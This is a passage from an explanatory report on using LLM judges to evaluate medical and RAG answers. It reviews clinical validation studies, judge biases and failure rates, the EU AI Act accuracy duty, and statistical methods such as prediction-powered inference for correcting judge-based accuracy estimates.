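Choosing a judge from a different model family may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. After controlling for accuracy, being from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models had more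 errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues also graded other models against one model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The Mayo judge should be less prone to this, since it can check a response against approved guidance.

Using the same model for AIVA and the judge doesn't invalidate the Mayo results. The 35 false passes already include the errors that physicians spotted but both AIVA and the judge missed. But the study can't show how many of the 35 resulted from sharing a model. The team could find out by running judges from other companies on the same 1,285 responses and counting how many of the 35 each one catches. The physicians' labels already exist, so the only new cost would be the model calls.

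Haider and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2026 study, had already pointed out this weakness. One of their automatic checks in 2025 used the same model that had written the answers, and they planned to add outside models in future.

The team will soon have to repeat some of the validation anyway. Google Cloud listed 16 October 2026, about three weeks after the paper came out, as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If only the judge's model changes, the team can test the new judge on the labelled responses, but if AIVA's model changes too, its answers will differ and physicians will have to label a new sample.

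### Few refusals, repeated patients and ungraded harm

The judge's ability to recognise when AIVA should have declined is uncertain. The physicians found only 33 such responses, and the judge passed five of them, a false-pass rate of 15% (95% interval about 7% to 31%). Some of these errors may be trivial, such as an unsupported answer about insurance, but others could involve medical advice without approved evidence.

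The published intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they treat all 1,285 interactions as independent, although each patient contributed about 11 on average. The judge may make the same mistake several times with one patient, such as someone who writes unclear messages about an unusual operation. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one patient's interactions, the interval for overall agreement would be about 40% wider, at roughly 91% to 95% instead of 91.7% to 94.5%. Resampling whole patients instead of single interactions would account for this. All the patients came from one health system and used one assistant, so another hospital would need its own check.

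A more serious gap is that the results don't separate errors by possible harm. A vague answer about scarring and a failure to send someone with chest pain to hospital each count as one faulty response. The 35 false passes could all be minor, or a few could be dangerous. The judge records the severity of any safety concern, but Collaco and colleagues don't compare those ratings with the physicians' views. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, and none tested whether a judge could tell minor errors from life-threatening ones.

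Physicians can grade errors by their potential for harm. In 2025, they reviewed AIVA's four errors on the simulated questions and rated all four low. A team could test judges on dangerous errors that are too rare to appear in a sample of real use by inserting them deliberately, as Ghafouri did. In Ghafouri's tests, MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, was the only one of the six judges to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

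Collaco and colleagues conclude that the judge should assist physicians, not replace them. They don't claim it is equivalent to a physician, and they cite less favourable clinical results, including a study in which the best judge matched human evaluators on only four of 11 criteria. They suggest that the judge screen large numbers of responses and refer the uncertain or potentially unsafe ones to physicians. The judge already rates its confidence in each verdict, but the paper doesn't report whether the 35 false passes had low ratings. Physicians would not see any false passes the judge was confident about, unless the hospital also had someone read a random sample of the responses that passed.

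## What changes when a judge replaces a clinical panel

The judge that Collaco and colleagues tested at the Mayo Clinic reached a kappa of 0.852 with physicians, but a hospital also needs to know which decisions would change if a judge replaced the physicians. Pakull and colleagues tested this in an audit led from University Hospital Essen and published in November 2026. The audit covers German clinical summaries and letters, not question answering. It is still relevant to RAG judges because language models wrote nearly all of the texts from hospital documents, much as a RAG system writes answers from retrieved passages, and because the judges gave verdicts in formats that RAG teams use.

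### Six judges and four kinds of text

The six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. This matters because European data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside commercial servers. The models ranged from 24 to 235 billion parameters and included the medical model MedGemma. Clinicians had rated all the texts in earlier studies, so the judges' scores couldn't influence the clinicians.

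| Texts | Who rated them | The judge's task |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Three or four clinicians, on seven criteria | Score each criterion from 1 to 5 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | At least four raters, on ten criteria | Score eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answer yes or no on two |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Four clinicians, on five criteria | Choose the better summary |
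| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Two oncologists | Decide whether the section contains an error |

Each judge ran with three prompts. The baseline prompt used the wording the clinicians saw on screen. The rule prompt added definitions from the clinicians' training codebook, and the example prompt added sample judgments. In a fourth set-up, three of the models decided by majority vote.

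### Replacing the panel

For each format, Pakull and colleagues ran a decision-impact test. They picked a judge that agreed well with the clinicians and counted how many of the panel's decisions would change if the judge made them instead.

| Decision | Judge and prompt | Effect of replacing the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score category | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 57.2% changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
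| Better discharge summary | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 41.7% changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Serious error in a letter | Qwen3-235B Instruct with rules | 10.2% missed | 5% to 18% |

These results probably flatter the judges a little, since the choice of judge depended on the same texts.

The 57.2% is hard to interpret because a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as one from 1 to 5, and a single clinician would also differ from the panel on many items. The case study doesn't compare individual clinicians with the panel, but another part of the audit does. On the report summaries, the average clinician's error was 0.53 points, and every judge did significantly worse. On the nursing summaries, the average clinician's error was 0.82 points, and most judges did about as well.

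The direction of the errors is more worrying, because a hospital using the judge's scores would overestimate accuracy, the quality that matters most for safety. On the report summaries, gpt-oss-120b's scores were on average 0.66 points too high for accuracy, 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.48 points too low for thoroughness.

The clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and they called the rest ties. The judge chose the model's summary in 33.7% and never declared a tie. Ties account for up to 8 points of the 41.7%, but the judge reversed a clear preference in about a third of the comparisons.

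The most sensitive judge missed 10.2% of the errors that the oncologists rated major or critical. Across all judges and prompts, the share of these errors caught ranged from 13%, for MedGemma with the rule prompt, to 90%.

### How agreement stayed high

Pooled agreement often looked good despite these failures. The judges' AC2 across all criteria ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries, and their median AC1 was about 0.84 on the letters. Values above 0.80 are usually labelled "almost perfect".

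The audit used quadratic weights for AC2, which count a one-point difference on a five-point scale as 94% agreement. If clinicians gave every summary a 4 and the judge gave every summary a 5, AC2 would be 0.88 even though every score differed.

For the letters, the cause is that most sections contained no serious error. The published miss rate is consistent with 9 missed errors among 88 faulty sections. If that is right, a judge that flagged nothing would have an AC1 of about 0.86, slightly above the median of the real judges.

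The most sensitive judge had the lowest AC1, 0.517, because it raised many false alarms. On the same assumption, it flagged about 200 sound sections along with the 79 faulty ones, so clinicians would have to read about 280 of the 710 sections to find most of the serious errors. A hospital may find that workload reasonable, but it would rank this judge last if it chose by AC1.

### Unanimous clinicians, divergent judges

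When LLM judges scored summaries, their scores diverged most from the clinicians' where the clinicians agreed most with each other. Pakull and colleagues compared the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the clinicians' scores, separately for items with low, medium and complete agreement. They suggest that judges tend towards average scores even when the clinicians give extreme ones.

Part of the pattern comes from the measure. If two clinicians give a summary 4 and two give it 5, a judge's 4 overlaps with half the panel. If all four give it 5, a judge's 4 overlaps with none of them, although it is only one point away. When the audit instead measured distance from the clinicians' median, the judges' errors were slightly smaller on items where the clinicians agreed more.

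The result still matters for safety. Items on which experts agree unanimously have the most trustworthy labels, so a judge's disagreement with them is hard to attribute to a difference of opinion. A pooled average mixes these items with disputed ones, where almost any score will match some expert's. Pakull and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement, which requires no extra labelling if several experts have already rated each item.

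When comparing discharge summaries, however, the judges did worst when the clinicians were split, partly because the judges rarely chose a tie.

### Order, authorship and extra rules

Each judge compared every pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 17% of comparisons for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the most consistent judge, and in 34% for MedGemma. MedGemma agreed with the clinicians 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

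Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every judge favoured model-written text. Their main evidence is that moving the human-written summary from first to second place switched many votes to the model's summary and few the other way (32% and 2% for MedGemma). But a judge that switches to the model's summary has chosen the first summary both times, so the imbalance shows a preference for first place rather than for model-written text.

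Other evidence for an authorship bias is suggestive at best. The judge in the case study chose model-written summaries far more often than the clinicians did, but so would a judge that made random mistakes, because the clinicians hardly ever chose them. A clearer test would use pairs in which clinicians consider both summaries equally good.

More detailed instructions didn't reliably help, and no prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. The rule prompt increased the scoring error of all six models, even though its definitions came from the material used to train the clinicians. On the letters, it raised four models' error detection rates by 7 to 10 percentage points but lowered MedGemma's by about 10 points. The example prompt improved every model's comparisons but lowered Qwen3-235B Instruct's error detection rate by about 15 points.

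Pakull and colleagues suspect that written rules override how a model already interprets words such as "accurate", while examples refine it, but they didn't test this explanation. In practice, a team has to validate a prompt again in each format, even when the model stays the same.

All six judges date from 2025, and the audit included no closed models, so the strongest current systems may do better. The texts also came from one hospital.

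### A more favourable result from Wisconsin

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more positive conclusion about English summaries of patient records. Seven physicians had scored the summaries with a nine-part rubric, which the Essen studies later adapted. On 40 test summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). This statistic compares the differences between items with the differences between raters, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

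Croxford and colleagues used ICC(3,k), a form of the statistic that measures consistency and, like Pearson correlation, ignores a constant difference between raters. The judge usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more, and this leniency didn't lower its ICC. A group of three o3-mini judges that debated each summary had a lower correlation, 0.768, but its errors were balanced between too high and too low, so it might be the better choice for a hospital with a fixed pass mark.

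The "k" means the figure describes the reliability of averaged ratings, which is higher than that of single ratings. If the physicians' median and the judge's median count as two raters, the equivalent figure for one rater is 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was similar on the same data, at 0.677.

Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the seven physicians with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. The Essen test replaced the whole panel, but here six physicians remained, so a single poor rater could not have changed that reliability much.

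The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. The Wisconsin judge's AC2 was 0.826, within the range that the Essen judges reached on report summaries. Much of the difference in the conclusions comes from what each team measured after agreement. Croxford and colleagues note that question answering would need its own validation.

### Answers for health workers in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The answers came from five language models and local clinicians. Six Rwandan doctors rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two doctors rated each answer, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five LLM judges rated the same answers.

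A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, matched them on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was usually too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually too lenient.

Even the four matches are weaker than they seem, because the test compares average scores, in which a judge's errors can cancel out. On individual answers, the judges agreed with one another much more than with the doctors. Weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between judges, 0.32 between doctors, and only 0.22 between judges and doctors.

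Combining judges helped little. The best weighted average of the five judges matched the doctors on five criteria, but Williams and colleagues had chosen the weights to fit the same doctors' scores. An equally weighted average matched them on only one criterion. In Essen, the majority vote didn't improve on single judges either.

All the judges failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score even though the doctors saw problems in some. The gap between MedGemma's scores and the doctors' was 0.24 points larger when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

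Williams and colleagues point out that some disagreements may be the doctors' mistakes, since there was no independent standard of correctness. They also cite OpenAI's HealthBench, in which a judge matched physicians on all 34 criteria. These were case-specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave a particular dose. The HealthBench result fits those for judges that check answers against a list of required facts, and suggests that teams should replace broad criteria such as "likelihood of harm" with narrower questions where they can.

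*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contrast in an earlier study of 1,080 answers to patients. Five judges averaged about 98% accuracy on whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, but 68% on missing content and 70% on the extent of possible harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

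### From a score to a safety decision

An unvalidated score can affect safety before anyone uses it to approve answers, often by influencing which model is chosen. For *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians checked the judge on nine question-answer pairs. Even if a judge got all nine right, its true error rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). Other teams rely on validation done elsewhere, as in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers about eye conditions that cites agreement in earlier work to support its accuracy judge.

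Relying on a judge that was validated on a different system is risky because the judge's errors can depend on the system it is judging. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written the answers. A hospital could therefore choose the model the judge scores highest over the one clinicians would prefer.

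The next decision is whether the chosen system is good enough to release. Suppose a hospital requires an average accuracy score of 4 out of 5, and its clinicians would give the system 3.4. A judge that scores 0.66 points too high, as in Essen, would give it 4.06, and the system would pass. A constant bias would matter less if the hospital had set the pass mark using the same judge's scores for a system that clinicians had approved.

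After release, the judge may be used to detect drops in answer quality. *Building Trust in AI*, health software company HealthEdge's account of its own methods, describes judges that score 1% to 5% of live requests. The company says this catches a drop in quality before users report it, but that depends on how many errors the judge misses.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a month, 100 of them dangerous, and the judge scores a random 2%. A judge that catches 90% of the dangerous answers it scores has about a 16% chance of flagging none all month. For a judge that catches 13%, the chance is about 77%. On the dashboard, a month without alarms would look the same as a month without dangerous answers. If the hospital had also used the weaker judge to choose and release the system, the judge's tendency to miss dangerous answers would have affected selection, release and monitoring.

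The studies measured changed verdicts, so they don't show how often these changes lead to harm. Pakull and colleagues consider current judges suitable for comparing versions of a model in a fixed test, provided the bias is reported, and for flagging texts for clinicians to read. They advise against unsupervised use. They also suggest storing each verdict with the model version, prompt, random seed and time, so that investigators can trace a bad decision to the judge that contributed to it.

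### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

Under *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, providers of high-risk systems will have to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions of use. The systems must also reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

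Some RAG systems in safety-critical workplaces will not count as high-risk. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which is one basis for classifying a system as high-risk. Its recitals exclude systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience. A tool that only helps engineers search manuals might therefore fall outside this definition, even though a wrong inspection interval could be dangerous.

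Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, names no metric and doesn't mention LLM judges, so its wording alone doesn't rule out a figure based on a judge's verdicts. The fire-safety judge scored GPT-4o's accuracy about ten points lower than the annotators did, and a buyer who saw only one of the two figures couldn't tell whether it came from the judge or the annotators. A useful declaration would state who or what labelled the answers and give the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates against experts. The provider would also need to recheck those rates after changing the model, since the duty to perform consistently continues after release.

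## Estimating a system's accuracy from an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can score 10,000 answers overnight, but the share it passes usually differs from the share that are correct. If experts have labelled a few hundred of the answers the judge scored, a team can use those labels to correct the judge's pass rate and calculate a margin of error. The correction depends on assumptions that often stop holding when the system changes.

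### Working back from the error rates

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, or 1 minus its false-fail rate. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or 1 minus its false-pass rate. The answers that pass are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones that slipped through:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

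true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The Mayo Clinic judge had a sensitivity of 0.946 and a specificity of 0.902. If a judge with these rates passes 85% of a new batch, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.85 + 0.902 − 1) / (0.946 + 0.902 − 1) = 0.752 / 0.848, or about 88.7%.

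Most answers here are correct, so false fails outnumber false passes and the raw pass rate is too low. If the system were right only half the time, the same judge would pass 52.2% of its answers, which is too high. The two kinds of error cancel out at an accuracy of about 64%.

The divisor, 0.848 in this case, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. It would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate. A small divisor magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The judge in the earlier example of 100 answers passed 88 of 90 correct ones and rejected 3 of 10 wrong ones, so its divisor is only 0.28. If it passes 95% of a large new batch, the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. The result would be 84% if the judge had rejected two of the ten wrong answers, and 93% if it had rejected four.

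The formula can also give an impossible result, which indicates a problem with the error rates. With the Mayo error rates, a pass rate of 97% gives an estimated accuracy of 103%. A judge that passes 94.6% of correct answers can't pass 97% of a large batch, so its error rates must have changed or the team measured them badly.

Lee and colleagues calculate the margin of error from the uncertainty in the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. With the Mayo study's 1,285 labels and 10,000 new answers, the margin around 88.7% is 1.8 points. Labelling 1,285 of the new answers and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 1.7 points. The judge therefore saves no labelling until the team scores the next version of the system, which needs no new labels provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

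Lee and colleagues also work out how good a judge must be for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for a system that is right half the time. By the same formula, they must reach 89% for a system that is right 80% of the time and 96% for one that is right 95% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, was good enough, but even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

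### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a different correction. The team subtracts the annotators' average from the judge's average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the unlabelled answers.

In an invented example, the judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. Annotators label another 300 answers from the same system and mark 240 (80%) correct. Of these 300, the judge passes 24 that the annotators fail and fails 6 that they pass, so its pass rate is too high by (24 − 6) / 300 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 79%.

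The margin of error has two parts, one from the labelled answers and one from the rest:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / labelled answers + variance of its verdicts / other answers)

Each false pass counts as an error of +1, each false fail as −1 and each matching verdict as 0. The average squared error is 30 / 300 = 0.1, so the variance of the errors is 0.1 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the verdicts is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0964 / 300 + 0.1275 / 10,000) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

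With the 300 human labels alone, the estimate would be 80% and the margin of error 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 0.045, or 4.5 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin about as much as 180 extra human labels would. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled answers, so having the judge score 100,000 more answers would barely reduce it.

The table shows how many labels the team would need for other margins, with the same judge and 10,000 judged answers:

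| Margin of error | Labels needed with the judge | Labels needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 150 | about 250 |
| 3 points | about 440 | about 680 |
| 2 points | about 1,060 | about 1,540 |

The error-rate formula does worse on these data. The judge's sensitivity is 234 / 240 = 0.975 and its specificity is 36 / 60 = 0.60, so the formula gives 78.3% with a margin of about 5.5 points, which is wider than the margin from the human labels alone.

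Prediction-powered inference can also do worse than human labels alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are inaccurate. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74, which cuts the margin from 3.6 points to 3.4.

### ARES and its 300 labels

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) brought prediction-powered inference to RAG evaluation. Most teams now prompt a general model as the judge, but ARES trained small judges for each document collection. A language model wrote questions and answers from the collection's passages, and ARES added bad examples, such as unrelated passages and answers that contradicted the text. It then trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a text classifier with 304 million parameters, one each to judge whether the passage was relevant, whether the answer was faithful to it,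 and whether the answer was relevant to the question. None judged whether the answer was correct.

For the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine artificial RAG systems for each of six datasets. They mixed good and bad examples to raise the share of good ones from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points, so the correct ranking was known. With 300 human labels, ARES ranked the systems with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.92 for both passage relevance and answer relevance. Ragas averaged 0.87 for passages and 0.79 for answers. Labelling 150 examples from each system, 1,350 in all, gave 0.81 for passages and 0.86 for answers. On ten real RAG systems, ARES averaged 0.91 for passages and 0.97 for answers.

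Many of the bad examples were passages or answers taken at random from Wikipedia, which are easier to spot than a plausible answer with the wrong inspection interval. The trained judges still worked when the dataset changed, but tau fell to 0.33 when Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied a judge trained on English to other languages, and to 0.28 when they applied it to program code.

ARES needed at least about 100 to 150 labels to reliably tell the artificial systems apart. When it ranked systems by passage relevance on questions from Google users, tau rose from 0.44 with 100 labels to 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400.

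A weakness of ARES is that it used the same labels to decide when to stop training each judge and to measure that judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge is independent of the labelled items. If it isn't, the measured errors will probably be too small. Likewise, a team that uses 300 labelled answers to improve a judge's prompt needs a separate set of labelled answers for the correction.

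Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the correction improved the ranking (average tau was about 0.88 without it), but the reason is also unclear. The nine systems shared one set of labels, so the simple formula subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves the order unchanged.

### When 5,000 verdicts are worth 35 labels

Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) found in *The RAT* that a judge with many false passes adds very little to human labels. Their Bayesian model estimates how often the search finds every document needed, how often the system then abstains, and how often its answers are right. The model estimates the judge's error rates from items with both human and judge labels, and treats the judge's verdicts on other items as noisy evidence.

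One experiment started with 200 labelled questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia articles, and added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. "Proper behaviour" in the table means abstaining after a failed search or answering correctly after a successful one.

| Judged questions added | Width of 95% interval, correct answers | Width of 95% interval, proper behaviour |
|---|---|---|
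| 0 | 12.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 500 | 11.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 5,000 | 11.5 points | 8.0 points |

For correct answers, about 35 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much as the 5,000 verdicts did. The estimate's average error stayed at about 2.3 points.

The judge passed 57% of the answers, although only 30% counted as correct. Its false-pass rate was 43%. Some of the false passes may have been good answers, because only exact matches with the reference counted as correct. The judge also assessed relevance, following ARES, and relevance is a looser standard than correctness. When the judge and the labels apply different standards, a team would probably gain more from aligning the judge's prompt with the labels than from collecting thousands more verdicts.

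Von Däniken and colleagues found that human labels of the search results usually gave more information about whether the system behaved properly than labels of its answers. If the search failed, the only proper response is to abstain, and software can detect whether the system abstained without a human label. An annotator needs to check the answer only if the search succeeded and the system answered.

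### A ceiling on the saving

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much a judge can save at best. They consider corrections that are right on average whatever the judge's bias, using a random sample of labels from the system under test. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

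where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the invented example with 300 labels, ρ² is about 0.44, so the judge makes each label worth at most 1.8.

They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system answers correctly. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

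The reason is that a good system makes few mistakes. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and the judge is wrong 6% of the time, the judge's own errors outnumber the errors it is supposed to count. The following calculation uses a judge with the Mayo error rates on four imaginary systems:

| System's accuracy | Judge's agreement with the truth | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
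| 80% | 94% | 3.0 labels |
| 90% | 94% | 2.2 labels |
| 95% | 94% | 1.6 labels |
| 99% | 95% | 1.1 labels |

The judge saves fewer human labels as the system improves, even though its agreement with those labels hardly changes. Dorner and colleagues prove that agreement below 100%, however high, doesn't by itself guarantee any saving. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of less than 2, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

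A judge can do better if judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. A RAG judge with a reference answer may have an easier task than the system, since it only has to compare two answers.

### When the assumptions stop holding

Basic prediction-powered inference requires experts to label a random sample of answers from the same setting as the answers that only the judge scores. If the experts label answers to questions that engineers asked in a pilot, and the judge then scores answers to questions from outside contractors, the judge's average error may differ between the two groups.

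That average error changes with the system's accuracy, even if the judge treats correct and wrong answers just as before. In the invented example, the judge passed 97.5% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens if the team keeps subtracting 6 points after the system changes:

| True accuracy | Pass rate | Pass rate minus 6 points | Error-rate formula |
|---|---|---|---|
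| 70% | 80.3% | 74.3% | 70% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 90% | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula for this reason. It allows the share of wrong answers to differ between the labelled set and the set being evaluated, but it still assumes that the judge passes the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong answers in both sets.

A new answering model can break that assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's answers (0.38).

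| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate formula, same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates gave a much worse result than leaving them uncorrected, and the problem was not visible in the interval. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before using the same rates for both, and making a weaker claim if the rates differ.

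A new document collection can cause a similar error. Suppose a team adds tunnel manuals full of tables, and the judge's false-pass rate rises from 9.8% to 30% while its sensitivity stays at 0.946. If the system is now 80% correct, the judge passes 81.7% of its answers. Applying the formula with the old rates gives 84.8%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected figure.

An average across subjects can hide such a change. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), several judges' confidence seemed to match their accuracy reasonably well overall, but the match varied considerably between subjects.

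*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it scores change. A provider can also update the judge's model without notice. To detect that, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set, a collection of human-labeled items on which the team reruns the judge at intervals. The items and labels never change, so a shift in the scores beyond normal run-to-run variation must come from the judge.

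An anchor set contains no answers about the new tunnel manuals, so it can't show whether the same judge makes more mistakes on them. The team needs fresh labels from current use to find out, even if it uses statistical methods. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which compares several corrections, leaves changes in answer style and in the share of correct answers to future work.

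All these corrections also treat the annotators' labels as true, so they can't remove a mistake that the annotators share. More labels from the same people would make the estimate more precise without correcting that mistake.

### Why single verdicts stay unsafe

The correction adjusts the estimate of average accuracy but doesn't change the judge's verdict on any individual answer. In the invented example, about 2,100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, and the judge passes 40% of them, or about 840. Roughly one in ten of the answers that pass is therefore wrong, and the corrected figure of 79% can't be used to identify which ones.

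ARES shows that a judge can be wrong about many individual replies and still yield an accurate average after correction. On one set of 707 chat replies, its judge was right about the faithfulness of only 62.5%. After correction with 200 labels, the estimated share of faithful replies was 47.8%, two points above the true figure of 45.8%.

Even with the much better Mayo error rates and a pass rate of 85%, about 110 of the 8,500 answers that pass would be wrong, or 1.3%. That is an average over easy and hard questions, so the risk could be far higher for load limits than for office phone numbers. A team that wants a reliable figure for load limits has to label a separate sample of those answers. If only 30 of its 300 labelled answers are about load limits, and 24 of those are correct, the margin of error from those labels alone is about 14 percentage points.
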